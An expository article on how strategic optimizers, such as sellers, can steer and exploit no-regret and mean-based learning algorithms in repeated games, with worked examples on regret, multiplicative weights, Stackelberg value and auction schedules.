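# How strategic counterparts can steer and exploit learning algorithms

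## Repeated games, regret and the benchmark for manipulation

No-regret learning is a family of methods for making the same decision many times without knowing in advance how well each option will do. After each round, the method shifts its choices toward options that have done well. Over many rounds, it is mathematically guaranteed to earn almost as much as it would have by always choosing the single best option. Mathematicians have studied such methods since the 1950s. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) lists sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads among the businesses that now rely on learning algorithms.

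The no-regret guarantee holds for every sequence of payoffs, including one that an adversary picks round by round, but it does not rule out exploitation. An algorithm that reacts to past payoffs is predictable, so someone who knows its rule can accept a slightly lower payoff now to get a useful reaction later. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) started this line of work in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, which studies a seller who plans against a buyer's bidding algorithm. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extended the question to two-player games in general in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*.

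In their model two players repeat the same game for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the optimizer picks an action $a_t$ while the learner picks an action $b_t$. The optimizer receives $u_O(a_t,b_t)$, the learner receives $u_L(a_t,b_t)$, and payoffs add up over the rounds without discounting. The learner's choices come from a learning algorithm that reacts to past payoffs. That algorithm needs no information about the optimizer's goals, or even about there being an opponent: all it takes in is a payoff $r_t(b)=u_L(a_t,b)$ for each available action $b$. The optimizer knows or anticipates the algorithm and plans over the whole interaction. (Some authors call this player the leader, the seller or the principal.)

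### External regret and swap regret

External regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the single best fixed action in every round:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(b_t).$$

A learner is no-regret when its expected external regret grows more slowly than $T$, written $o(T)$, so that regret per round shrinks to zero. For example, regret of $2\sqrt{T}$ qualifies, but regret of $T/100$ does not, even though it is small in a short game.

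Regret compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. A more demanding benchmark would be the best sequence of actions, but Blum and Mansour show in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that no algorithm can guarantee a total reward close to that sequence's. With $N$ actions, an adversary can assign a reward of 1 each round to whichever action the learner is least likely to play and 0 to the rest. Over $T$ rounds, the learner then expects at most $T/N$ in total, while the best sequence earns $T$.

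Swap regret is a more demanding standard that still leaves the learner a chance. It is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with the best substitute for those rounds:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi(b_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(b_t),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of assigning a substitute to each action. Blum and Mansour's illustration is an investor's complaint: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Assigning the same substitute to every action is one of the permitted choices of $\pi$, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. It can be much larger. An example in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on regret, needs only three actions, here A, B and C:

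| Round | A pays | B pays | C pays | Learner plays | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C | 1 |

The learner earns 1 over the three rounds. Always playing any one of A, B or C would also have earned 1, so external regret is zero. If the learner had played B whenever it played A, and A whenever it played B, while leaving C unchanged, it would have earned 3, so swap regret is 2. If the three rounds repeat until round $T$, external regret stays at zero and swap regret grows to $2T/3$. The learner does perfectly on the usual test, external regret, even though it chooses the wrong action in two of every three rounds, in a pattern anyone could see in its record of play.

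Each kind of regret corresponds to an equilibrium concept. When every player's external regret vanishes, the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing beforehand to a fixed action. Hartline also shows that when every player's swap regret vanishes, the record approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by deviating even after learning the action the distribution assigned them.

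Both definitions compare the learner with an alternative *on the payoff sequence that actually occurred*. But if the learner had behaved differently, a strategic opponent might have done so too, and the payoffs would have changed. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) likewise argue, from the optimizer's side, that a bound on the learner's regret is little guide to what an opponent can gain by choosing the sequence strategically.

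### Multiplicative weights

The standard no-regret algorithm is the multiplicative weights rule, also known as Hedge or exponential weights. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, report that machine learning, optimization and game theory each discovered it independently. Every action starts with weight 1. After each round the learner multiplies the weight of action $b$ by $(1+\varepsilon)^{r_t(b)}$, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. Write $S_t(b)$ for the total payoff of $b$ before round $t$. The probability of playing $b$ in round $t$ is then

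$$p_t(b)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^{S_t(b)}}{\sum_{b'}(1+\varepsilon)^{S_t(b')}}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. Hartline works an example with $\varepsilon=1$, so that an action's weight doubles whenever it pays 1. Suppose that action 1 pays in the first two rounds and action 2 pays in the next two:

| Round | Payoffs (action 1, action 2) | Weights | Probabilities | Expected payoff |
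|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

The learner's expected total payoff is 1.7, and either fixed action would have earned 2, so its regret is 0.3. Action 1 earns nothing in rounds 3 and 4, yet the learner still favours it in those rounds because the two good early rounds still count in full. The weights become equal only after round 4. If an action has a longer run of good rounds, it takes a longer run of bad rounds to cancel it.

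A learning rate of 1 is far too high for serious use. For $N$ actions and a general $\varepsilon$, the rule's expected total payoff is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{OPT}-\frac{\ln N}{\varepsilon},$$

where OPT is the total payoff of the best fixed action. At $\varepsilon=1$ this is negative and promises nothing. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ balances the two losses and caps regret at $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With two actions and a million rounds the cap is about 1,665, or less than 0.002 per round. (This choice of $\varepsilon$ requires knowing $T$. If $T$ is unknown, Blum and Mansour note, the learner can guess it and double the guess whenever it runs out, at the cost of a constant factor.)

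The proof is short and tracks the total weight of all actions. Blum and Mansour, and also Arora and colleagues, give a version that counts losses. If the learner expects a payoff of $F_t$ in round $t$, the total weight grows in that round by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon F_t$, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon F_t}$. The total starts at $N$, so it ends no higher than $N e^{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{ALG}}$, where ALG is the learner's expected total payoff. It also ends no lower than the weight of the best action alone, which is $(1+\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{OPT}}$. Combining these two limits and taking logarithms gives the bound. The best action can't build up a large weight unless the learner has been earning as well. The argument doesn't depend on where the payoffs came from, so the guarantee covers adversaries.

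A learner must randomize to guarantee low regret against an adversary. Suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, a rule called follow the leader. An adversary can predict the next choice, assign it a payoff of 0 and assign every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing in $T$ rounds. At least one of the $N$ actions was played no more than $T/N$ times, and always playing that action would have earned at least $T(1-1/N)$. The same strategy works against any deterministic rule. Follow the leader is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as Hartline notes, and it fails only when someone can set payoffs in anticipation of the learner's choices.

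However, randomizing hides only the action drawn in each round. The probabilities remain a fixed function of the history, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis model the learner as a known deterministic rule that turns past payoffs into a probability for each action. An optimizer who knows the rule and the payoffs can compute the learner's probabilities for any future round under any plan of its own. That is enough for planning because the luck of individual draws averages out over many rounds.

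### Mean-based learners

Most exploitation results do not depend on the exact formula for the weights. They use a looser property, which Braverman and colleagues introduced under the name *mean-based*. A learning algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if, in every round $t$ and for every pair of actions $b$ and $b'$,

$$S_t(b)<S_t(b')-\gamma T\quad\text{implies}\quad p_t(b)\le\gamma.$$

So an action that trails another by more than $\gamma T$ in total past payoff gets a probability of at most $\gamma$. The algorithm is mean-based, without qualification, if this holds for some $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. (Braverman and colleagues include round $t$ itself in the totals, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stop just before it. One round's payoff makes no difference in the limit.)

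Braverman and colleagues prove that three standard algorithms qualify:

- Multiplicative weights qualifies almost by inspection, because the ratio of two actions' probabilities falls exponentially in the gap between their totals.
- Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to each action's total and plays whichever comes out on top. A big enough gap swamps the noise. Against an opponent who adapts, the learner should draw fresh noise every round.
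- EXP3 is multiplicative weights for a learner who sees only the payoff of the action it played. It divides that payoff by the probability of having played the action, which gives estimates that are correct on average, and it keeps a small minimum probability on every action so that the estimates do not blow up.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis add several relatives of multiplicative weights that are also mean-based under suitable learning rates. These algorithms use other penalties to keep the probabilities spread out.

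For multiplicative weights, Braverman and colleagues use $\gamma=2\ln(T\varepsilon)/(T\varepsilon)$ in the mean-based condition. With three actions and a million rounds, $\gamma$ is about 0.013, so an action that trails by some 13,000 points has at most a 1.3% chance of selection. With ten thousand rounds, $\gamma$ is nearly 0.09 and the condition is fairly loose. For EXP3, $\gamma$ shrinks even more slowly, roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. Theorems about mean-based learners therefore describe long interactions and guarantee little about a game of fifty rounds.

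Being mean-based and being no-regret are separate properties. Follow the leader is an extreme case of a mean-based algorithm, since it plays every trailing action with probability zero, but an adversary can cause it very high regret. Some no-regret algorithms are not mean-based, including the no-swap-regret algorithms, which track regret separately for each action. An optimizer can easily predict a mean-based learner by adding up what each action would have earned the learner so far. Unless the totals are close, the learner will almost certainly play the action with the highest total.

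### The Stackelberg value

To say that an optimizer exploits a learner, one needs a figure for what it could have earned anyway. The usual choice comes from a model named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees the commitment and responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains it with a small game. The optimizer chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the optimizer's payoff comes first in each cell:

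| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up is better for the optimizer whatever the other player does. The other player can see this and plays Left, so the optimizer gets 1. If the optimizer can commit to Down, the other player's best response is Right, and the optimizer gets 2. The optimizer can do better still by committing to a random mixture that plays Up with probability $p$. Left is then worth $p$ to the other player and Right is worth $1-p$, so the other player chooses Right as long as $p$ is below one half, and the optimizer earns $3p+2(1-p)=2+p$ on average. This is 2.49 at $p=0.49$ and approaches 2.5 as $p$ approaches one half.

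The Stackelberg value is this limit, the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one fixed, possibly random strategy to which the other player best-responds:

$$V=\max_{\alpha}\;\max_{b\in \mathrm{BR}(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha,b).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the optimizer's mixture and $\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)$ is the set of best responses to it. The second maximum settles ties in the optimizer's favour. This matters in Conitzer's game, because at exactly $p=1/2$ the other player is indifferent, and a reply of Left would leave the optimizer with 0.5 instead of 2.5. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that in almost every game the best commitment is unique and, if it is mixed, creates a tie that could be broken to the optimizer's disadvantage. They also recount an earlier result that in almost every game the optimizer can get as close to $V$ as it likes, even when all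 ties go against it, by moving its mixture slightly away from the tie.

Backing away from the edge also lets an optimizer obtain $V$ from a learner. Commitment is a demanding assumption in a one-shot game. Announcing Down would achieve nothing, because the optimizer would gain by switching to Up once the other player had settled on Right. Against a no-regret learner, the optimizer can play the same mixture every round without announcing it, because the learner learns to best-respond to a fixed strategy.

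In Conitzer's game with $p=0.49$, the learner earns on average $0.51-0.49=0.02$ less per round from Left than from Right. Playing Left $n$ times therefore gives it an average regret of at least $0.02n$, so a learner whose regret is at most $R$ can expect to play Left at most $R/0.02$ times. With multiplicative weights and a million rounds, $R$ is about 1,665, which makes this limit about 83,000 rounds, or 8% of the total. The optimizer earns 2 less in each of those rounds, so its average payoff is at least 2.32. With a mixture slightly further from the tie, around $p=0.46$, the learner learns to play Right faster, and the optimizer's guaranteed average rises to about 2.42. As $T$ grows, the optimizer can move closer to the tie, and its average tends to 2.5.

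Deng and colleagues prove more generally that, against any no-regret learner and for any $\delta>0$, the optimizer can guarantee itself at least $(V-\delta)T-o(T)$. Their proof blends the best commitment $\alpha$, with $b$ as the desired response, with a small amount of another mixture $\alpha'$ against which $b$ is strictly better than every alternative. Against the blend, playing any action other than $b$ lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount per round, so a no-regret learner can play other actions in only $o(T)$ rounds.

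Deng and colleagues ensure that $\alpha'$ exists by assuming that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning no action that some mixture of its other actions matches or beats against everything the optimizer could do. To see why they need such an assumption, suppose two of the learner's actions always give the learner the same payoff, but one gives the optimizer 1 and the other gives it 0. If ties are broken in the optimizer's favour, its Stackelberg value is 1. But the learner could play the action that gives the optimizer 0 forever without any regret, and no mixture of the optimizer's actions would give it a reason to switch. A tiny random change to the payoffs would remove this tie, so the assumption limits the theorem only slightly.

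The result makes $V$ a fair benchmark, because the optimizer can secure roughly that much against any no-regret learner by playing the same strategy every round, without knowing which algorithm the learner runs. Only earnings above $V$ show that the optimizer has profited from the way the algorithm learns, and Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which an optimizer earns more than $V$ against a mean-based learner. Hartline accordingly calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value per round by a margin that does not vanish as the number of rounds grows.

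The benchmark is fair in the narrow sense that it doesn't count a loss as manipulation if a perfectly rational player would have suffered it too. In Conitzer's game, the learner gets 1 when both players move at once and only about 0.5 when the optimizer leads. A perfectly rational player facing the same commitment would also get about 0.5, so by Hartline's definition the optimizer has not manipulated the learner.

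## How changing course midway beats a mean-based learner

Deng and colleagues beat the Stackelberg value in a game where the optimizer has two actions and the learner has three. As before, the optimizer chooses the row and its payoff comes first in each cell. Here $e$ is a small positive constant, as in Hartline's presentation of the game.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, $e$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
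| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer makes money in only one cell, Bottom against Right. Suppose it plays Bottom with the same probability $q$ in every round. The learner then expects $e(1-q)-q$ from Left, $2q-1$ from Mid and 0 from Right. With $e=0.1$, its best responses are as follows:

| Probability of Bottom | Learner's best response | Optimizer's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/11 | Left | 0 |
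| between 1/11 and 1/2 | Right | $4q-2$, which is below 0 |
| above 1/2 | Mid | −2 |

The learner is indifferent at the two boundaries, and even if it breaks those ties in the optimizer's favour, the optimizer gets 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0. An optimizer that never changes its strategy can get the learner to play Right only by playing Top at least half the time, and it loses as much in a round of Top against Right as it gains in a round of Bottom against Right.

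### Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500

Now let the game last 1,000 rounds, and let the learner always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second:

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
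| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

(The learner has to break a tie in round 1 and again around round 551, so the figures could be off by a round or two.)

During the first half, Left gains 0.1 per round and Mid loses 1. After the switch, Left loses 1 per round, so its lead of 50 lasts for 50 rounds. Right then leads for the rest of the game, because its total stays at 0 while Mid's is still at -450. Mid recovers only 1 per round and draws level just as the game ends. The optimizer earns 900, or 0.9 per round, in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. For general $e$ and $T$ it earns $(1-e)T$, so its gain grows linearly with $T$.

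The profit comes from Mid's deficit. While Right leads, each round of Bottom earns the optimizer 2 and raises Mid's total by 1, and each round of Top does the reverse. The optimizer's earnings in those rounds are therefore twice the rise in Mid's total, and the rise has to stop at 0, where Mid overtakes Right. To earn much, the optimizer must first push Mid's total far below 0, which takes many rounds of Top. Those rounds are free only while the learner is playing Left. If Left were not in the game, the learner would play Right from the start, and the optimizer would lose 1,000 in the first half and win 1,000 back in the second. (With only two actions for the learner, Deng and colleagues prove that no plan gains a linear amount against a no-regret learner.)

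A positive $e$ lures the learner to Left during the first half. If $e$ were 0, Left would tie with Right during that half and the learner would have no reason to prefer it. A larger $e$ makes Left more attractive but also gives it a larger lead, which the optimizer has to erase after the switch while earning nothing.

The best time for a single switch is halfway through. If the optimizer switches after 400 rounds, it gains 720 over the 360 rounds when Right leads, but then loses 400 over the last 200 rounds, when Mid leads, for a net gain of 320. Switching after 600 rounds leaves only 340 profitable rounds, worth 680. Tracking Mid's total shows that plans with more switches cannot beat $(1-e)T$ against this learner either.

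### Regret on the same run

The learner earned 50, then lost 50, then earned nothing, for a total of 0. Over the same 1,000 rounds, it would have earned −450 by always playing Left and 0 by always playing Mid or always playing Right, so its external regret is 0.

Its swap regret is large. Take the rounds in which it played each action separately:

| Learner played | Rounds | It earned | Left would have earned | Mid would have earned | Right would have earned |
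|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 550 | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| Right | 450 | 0 | −450 | 450 | 0 |

Replacing Left with another action would not have helped the learner. But the optimizer played Bottom in all 450 rounds where the learner played Right, and Mid would have earned the learner 1 in each of them. So swap regret is 450, and in a longer game it grows as $(1-e)T/2$. External regret doesn't capture this because it evaluates Mid over the whole game, where Mid's losses of 500 in the first half cancel its gains of 500 in the second.

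By round 551, Mid has had a payoff of 1 in each of the last 50 rounds, but its total still includes the 500 earlier rounds in which its payoff was −1. Because the learner judges Mid by this total, it mistakenly keeps playing Right and misses out on the 1 per round it could now get from Mid.

A mean-based learner best-responds to the optimizer's *average* play so far. By round 550 the optimizer has played Bottom in one round out of eleven, and by round 1,000 in half of all rounds. Between those rounds, the average stays within the range of $q$ for which Right is the best response. So the optimizer plays Bottom every time but gets the response it would get to a mixture of Top and Bottom. As Hartline explains, a no-swap-regret learner would start a fresh record for Right once it began playing Right, and in that record Mid would look better almost immediately.

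### Learners that follow the totals less exactly

A typical mean-based learner doesn't switch the instant one total passes another. The mean-based condition puts no limit on how it plays actions whose totals are within $\gamma T$ of each other, and this leaves three stretches of uncertain play:

- about $\gamma T/e$ rounds at the start, before Left is clearly ahead
- $2\gamma T$ rounds around the moment when Right overtakes Left
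- the last $\gamma T$ rounds, when Mid has nearly caught up.

In all other rounds the learner plays the leading action with probability at least $1-2\gamma$. The optimizer can't lose more than 2 in any round, and $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so the uncertainty reduces its total payoff by only $o(T)$, and it still earns $(1-e)T-o(T)$. The schedule is the same for every mean-based learner, and the optimizer doesn't need to observe the learner's actions.

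Deng and colleagues set $e=\sqrt{\gamma}$ rather than a constant. The uncertain start then takes $\sqrt{\gamma}\,T$ rounds, and Left keeps its lead for about $\sqrt{\gamma}\,T/2$ rounds after the switch. Both periods shrink as a share of the game as $T$ grows, so the optimizer's average payoff tends to 1. Setting $e=\gamma$ would not work, because Left would never build a clear lead over Right. The drawback of their choice is that the game's payoffs change with $T$. With Hartline's constant, the optimizer earns slightly less, but every mean-based learner can be manipulated in the same game.

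How long does the game have to be? For multiplicative weights one can work out the learner's probabilities round by round. With $e=0.1$, payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the learning rate that gives the standard regret bound, the half-and-half schedule earns the optimizer roughly this much:

| Rounds | Optimizer's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 |
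| 1,000,000 | 0.87 |

The gain is positive even at 1,000 rounds, but it is far below the 0.9 that the optimizer gains against the simplified learner. Most of the shortfall comes from the first half. Left's advantage is only 0.1 per round, so the learner shifts toward it slowly and still plays it only 69% of the time after 500 rounds of Top. The optimizer loses 2 in every round in which the learner plays something else.

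Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, go through the same schedule from the learner's side. They charge the learner a loss of 1 for every uncertain round and for every round in which it plays Left against Bottom. With $e=\sqrt{\gamma}$, its losses come to at most $(\tfrac32\sqrt{\gamma}+2\gamma)T$. The best fixed action earns 0, so this is also a bound on external regret, and it grows more slowly than $T$. A learner can therefore keep its no-regret guarantee in this game while the optimizer earns nearly 1 per round. (Durmann and Kleber take this as a reason to call such learners predictable rather than exploitable, which depends on whether the learner ends up worse off.)

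### Steering the learner's totals

The example suggests a general way to plan. Since a mean-based learner follows the total payoffs of its $N$ actions, Deng and colleagues treat those totals as the coordinates of a point, the learner's *state*. The state starts at the origin, and the space around it divides into $N$ regions, one for each action:

$$S_j=\{(u_1,\dots,u_N) : u_j=\max(u_1,\dots,u_N)\}.$$

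While the state is in $S_j$, the learner plays action $b_j$. The optimizer's own choices move the state. If it plays a mixture $\alpha$ for a fraction $t$ of the game, the state moves by

$$t\,\bigl(u_L(\alpha,b_1),\dots,u_L(\alpha,b_N)\bigr),$$

where totals are now measured as multiples of $T$.

A plan is a list of steps $(\alpha_1,t_1),\dots,(\alpha_k,t_k)$ whose fractions add up to 1. If a step crosses from one region into another, the optimizer cuts it in two at the border, so that each step $i$ lies in a single region $S_{j_i}$. The plan $\pi$ then earns

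$$U(\pi)=t_1\,u_O(\alpha_1,b_{j_1})+\dots+t_k\,u_O(\alpha_k,b_{j_k})$$

per round. If a step runs along a border, the formula lets the optimizer choose which of the tied actions the learner plays, on the grounds that it could have moved the path slightly to one side.

The run above has three steps in this notation:

| Step | Region | State at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Contribution to $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
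| Top for 0.5 | Left leads | 0.05, −0.5, 0 | 0 |
| Bottom for 0.05 | Left leads | 0, −0.45, 0 | 0 |
| Bottom for 0.45 | Right leads | −0.45, 0, 0 | 0.9 |

Finding the best plan is a *control problem*, one of choosing inputs over time to steer a system along a profitable path.

An optimizer that plays the same mixture throughout moves the state in a straight line from the origin. Each region is a cone, meaning that if it contains a point it also contains every positive multiple of that point, so the line never leaves the region it starts in. The Stackelberg value is what the optimizer earns on the best straight line. It beats this value when it can earn more on a bent path, by preparing in one region and profiting in another. In the example, the even mixture of Top and Bottom keeps the state on the border between Right and Mid, so the state never enters the region where Left leads. Su and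 Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis likewise note that, in games generally, a profitable path may pass through states that repeated commitment would never reach.

Let $U^*$ be the highest value that any plan can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues prove that this is the right measure of what an optimizer can count on. For every $\delta>0$:

1. some schedule, fixed in advance, guarantees the optimizer at least $(U^*-\delta)T-o(T)$ against any mean-based learner
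2. no schedule fixed in advance guarantees $(U^*+\delta)T+o(T)$ against all of them.

To prove the first part, they have the optimizer follow a nearly optimal plan, playing each mixture for its share of the rounds. Randomness in the optimizer's draws moves the totals from their expected values by only about $\sqrt{T\log T}$. For most of the game, the leading action is ahead by a fixed fraction of $T$, which exceeds $\gamma T$ for large $T$, so the learner plays it. For the second part, they construct a learner that plays the action worst for the optimizer whenever several are within $\gamma T$ of the lead, which the mean-based condition permits. Any schedule that earned more than $U^*$ against this learner would translate into a plan worth more than $U^*$, which is impossible.

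For simplicity, the theorem assumes that the optimizer's actions together can push the state in every direction. The three-action example doesn't meet this assumption because the optimizer has only two actions, which is too few, but the direct argument above shows that $U^*=1-e$ is still achievable there.

The second part also leaves open whether an optimizer could get more than $U^*$ from one particular algorithm by exploiting how it behaves near ties. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) rules this out for another game, with two optimizer actions and three learner actions, and for games with slightly different payoffs. In these games, an optimizer facing multiplicative weights or a related algorithm can produce exactly the long-run patterns of play that the control problem allows.

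### Simplifying the path

Deng and colleagues point out three features that reduce the number of plans an optimizer has to consider.

Only differences between totals matter, because adding the same amount to every total doesn't change which action leads. One action can therefore serve as the zero point, and the state needs only $N-1$ coordinates. In the example, Right's total is always 0, so the learner's state is a point in a plane, with Left's total on one axis and Mid's on the other. The state starts at (0, 0), moves to (50, −500), then to (0, −450), and ends at (−450, 0).

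When the optimizer has two actions, *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* uses an even simpler map. The horizontal axis shows the number of rounds of Top so far, and the vertical axis shows the number of rounds of Bottom. With $e=0.1$, Left leads wherever there has been at most one round of Bottom for every ten of Top. Right leads from there up to the diagonal, and Mid leads above the diagonal. The optimizer's path goes 500 to the right and then 500 up, and the optimizer earns 2 per round from height 50 to height 500.

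When two consecutive steps lie within one region, the learner plays the same action throughout, so the optimizer can replace them with one step that uses their average mixture without changing its earnings or the state at the end. For example, the first two steps of the run, 500 rounds of Top and 50 of Bottom, become 550 rounds of a mixture that plays Top ten times in eleven. On the map, a straight line from the origin to (500, 50) replaces the corner. Once all such steps have merged, every turn in the path lies on a border between regions, so the optimizer only needs to search over border points.

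The merged version of this run is useful for calculation but risky to play as it stands, because it stays on the border between Left and Right throughout, where the two actions are tied. If the learner broke the tie toward Right for those 550 rounds, the optimizer would lose its entire profit of 900. The optimizer should therefore play Top slightly more often than ten times in eleven, or keep the original order and play all the Top rounds first.

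The optimizer can scale a plan to any number of rounds without changing its average earnings. Because the regions are cones, doubling the length of every step keeps the path in the same regions and doubles the total earnings. In the example, an optimizer facing 10,000 rounds should play Top for 5,000 of them rather than run the 1,000-round plan ten times. After the first run, Left is 450 points behind Right, and the optimizer would need another 4,500 rounds of Top to bring it level. The learner would play Right throughout those rounds, and the optimizer would lose 9,000 in total, ten times what it earned in the first run.

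In other games, going round again may pay. If a sequence of steps starts at some state $P$ and returns to it, the optimizer can travel to $P$ once and then repeat the loop, and over a long game its average approaches that of the loop. Scaling extends this to a spiral, a sequence that ends at $\lambda P$ for some $\lambda>1$. The optimizer can follow it with a copy $\lambda$ times as large, then one $\lambda^2$ times as large, and so on. (With $\lambda$ below 1, the copies would shrink toward the origin and use up only a limited number of rounds.)

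These observations led Deng and colleagues to conjecture that the best plan is always either a path from the origin with at most $N$ steps, each in a different region, or a loop or spiral with at most $N$ such steps. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* proves a closely related bound for games the size of this example, with two optimizer actions and three learner actions. In these games, the optimizer needs to consider only paths and spirals of at most three steps. For each possible order of the learner's actions, finding the best step lengths and mixtures is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The optimizer can therefore find its best plan by solving a few of these programs.

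For larger games, no limit is known on how many steps the best plan may need. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that no efficient method can come close to the best plan in every game unless P = NP, extending an earlier result about multiplicative weights from *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025). Even when a simple type of plan is available, it may not be the best. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) gives a case with four learner actions in which the best plan of a natural simple type earns at most 0.753 per round, while a less regular plan earns at least 0.764.

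## Auctions and contracts designed to exploit a learner

Finding the optimizer's best plan is hard in general, but sales and contracts have enough structure that researchers have found optimal or near-optimal plans. Braverman and colleagues began with a seller (the optimizer) who offers one item per round to a single buyer (the learner). The item's value to the buyer varies at random from round to round. The seller knows the probabilities but not the value in any given round. In their running example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time. Otherwise it is worth either 1/2 or 1, with equal chances, so the average value is 1/2.

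If the seller posts the same price in every round, a no-regret buyer soon learns to buy whenever its value is above the price. A price of 1/4 sells every time, a price of 1/2 sells half the time and a price of 1 sells a quarter of the time. Each price earns 1/4 per round, or $T/4$ in total. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no one-round selling scheme earns more from a single rational buyer than the best fixed price. So $T/4$ is the benchmark, and Hartline notes that it corresponds to the Stackelberg value.

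A buyer whose value varies needs a separate set of totals for each value. For example, one set records what each bid would have earned so far if the value had been 1/4 all along. A mean-based buyer looks up the set for its current value and almost always places the bid with the highest total. (The mathematics is the same if many buyers, each with a fixed value, take turns at random and the seller can't tell them apart.)

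### Giving the item away, then charging 1

Suppose that the seller accepts only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 costs nothing and wins nothing. A bid of 1 always wins, but the seller charges nothing for it in the first half of the game and 1 in the second half. With 1,200 rounds, the buyer's totals for bidding 1 develop as follows:

| Buyer's value | Total after round 600 | Change per round after that | Total returns to 0 |
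|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | −3/4 | after round 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −1/2 | after round 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | never |

The total for bidding 0 is always 0, so the buyer bids 1 as long as the total in the table is positive. When the buyer's value is 1/4, it pays four times that value until round 800 and then stops. When the buyer's value is 1/2, it pays twice that value until the end of the game.

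Between rounds 601 and 800 the seller therefore sells every item at a price of 1, which brings in 200. In the last 400 rounds it sells only when the value is 1/2 or 1, which is half the time, and earns another 200. Its total is 400, or $T/3$, while the best fixed price would have earned 300. On average, the game works out like this for the buyer:

| Buyer's value | Rounds with this value | Items received | Worth to the buyer | Paid | Net |
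|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 600 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |

The buyer has no external regret at any value. At values 1/4 and 1/2 it earned 0, the same as if it had always bid 0, and at value 1 it bid 1 throughout.

### What extra bids add

The items would be worth 600 to the buyer if it received one in every round, so the seller still falls 200 short. The buyer keeps 150 of this in the rounds when its value is 1. The other 50 is lost because items go unsold in the last third of the game, when the buyer's value is 1/4.

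Braverman and colleagues recover nearly all of it by adding more bids, each with its own schedule. At first, a bid wins nothing and costs nothing. Then it opens and wins the item for free, and after that it wins the item at a price of 1. The bids open one after another, and the later ones have shorter free periods. For the example distribution, their formulas allow this schedule over 10,000 rounds, with 25 bids in all:

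| | Wins nothing | Wins the item for free | Wins the item for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bid | – | rounds 1–750 | from round 751 |
| Second bid | rounds 1–1,000 | rounds 1,001–1,675 | from round 1,676 |
| Third bid | rounds 1–1,900 | rounds 1,901–2,508 | from round 2,509 |

When the buyer's value is 1/4, the first bid's total reaches 187.5 by round 750, then falls by 3/4 per round and reaches zero after 250 paid rounds, at round 1,000. By then the buyer has received an item in every round and paid 1 in a quarter of them, so it has paid exactly what the items were worth to it. The second bid opens in the next round, and the buyer moves to it and repeats the pattern on a slightly smaller scale.

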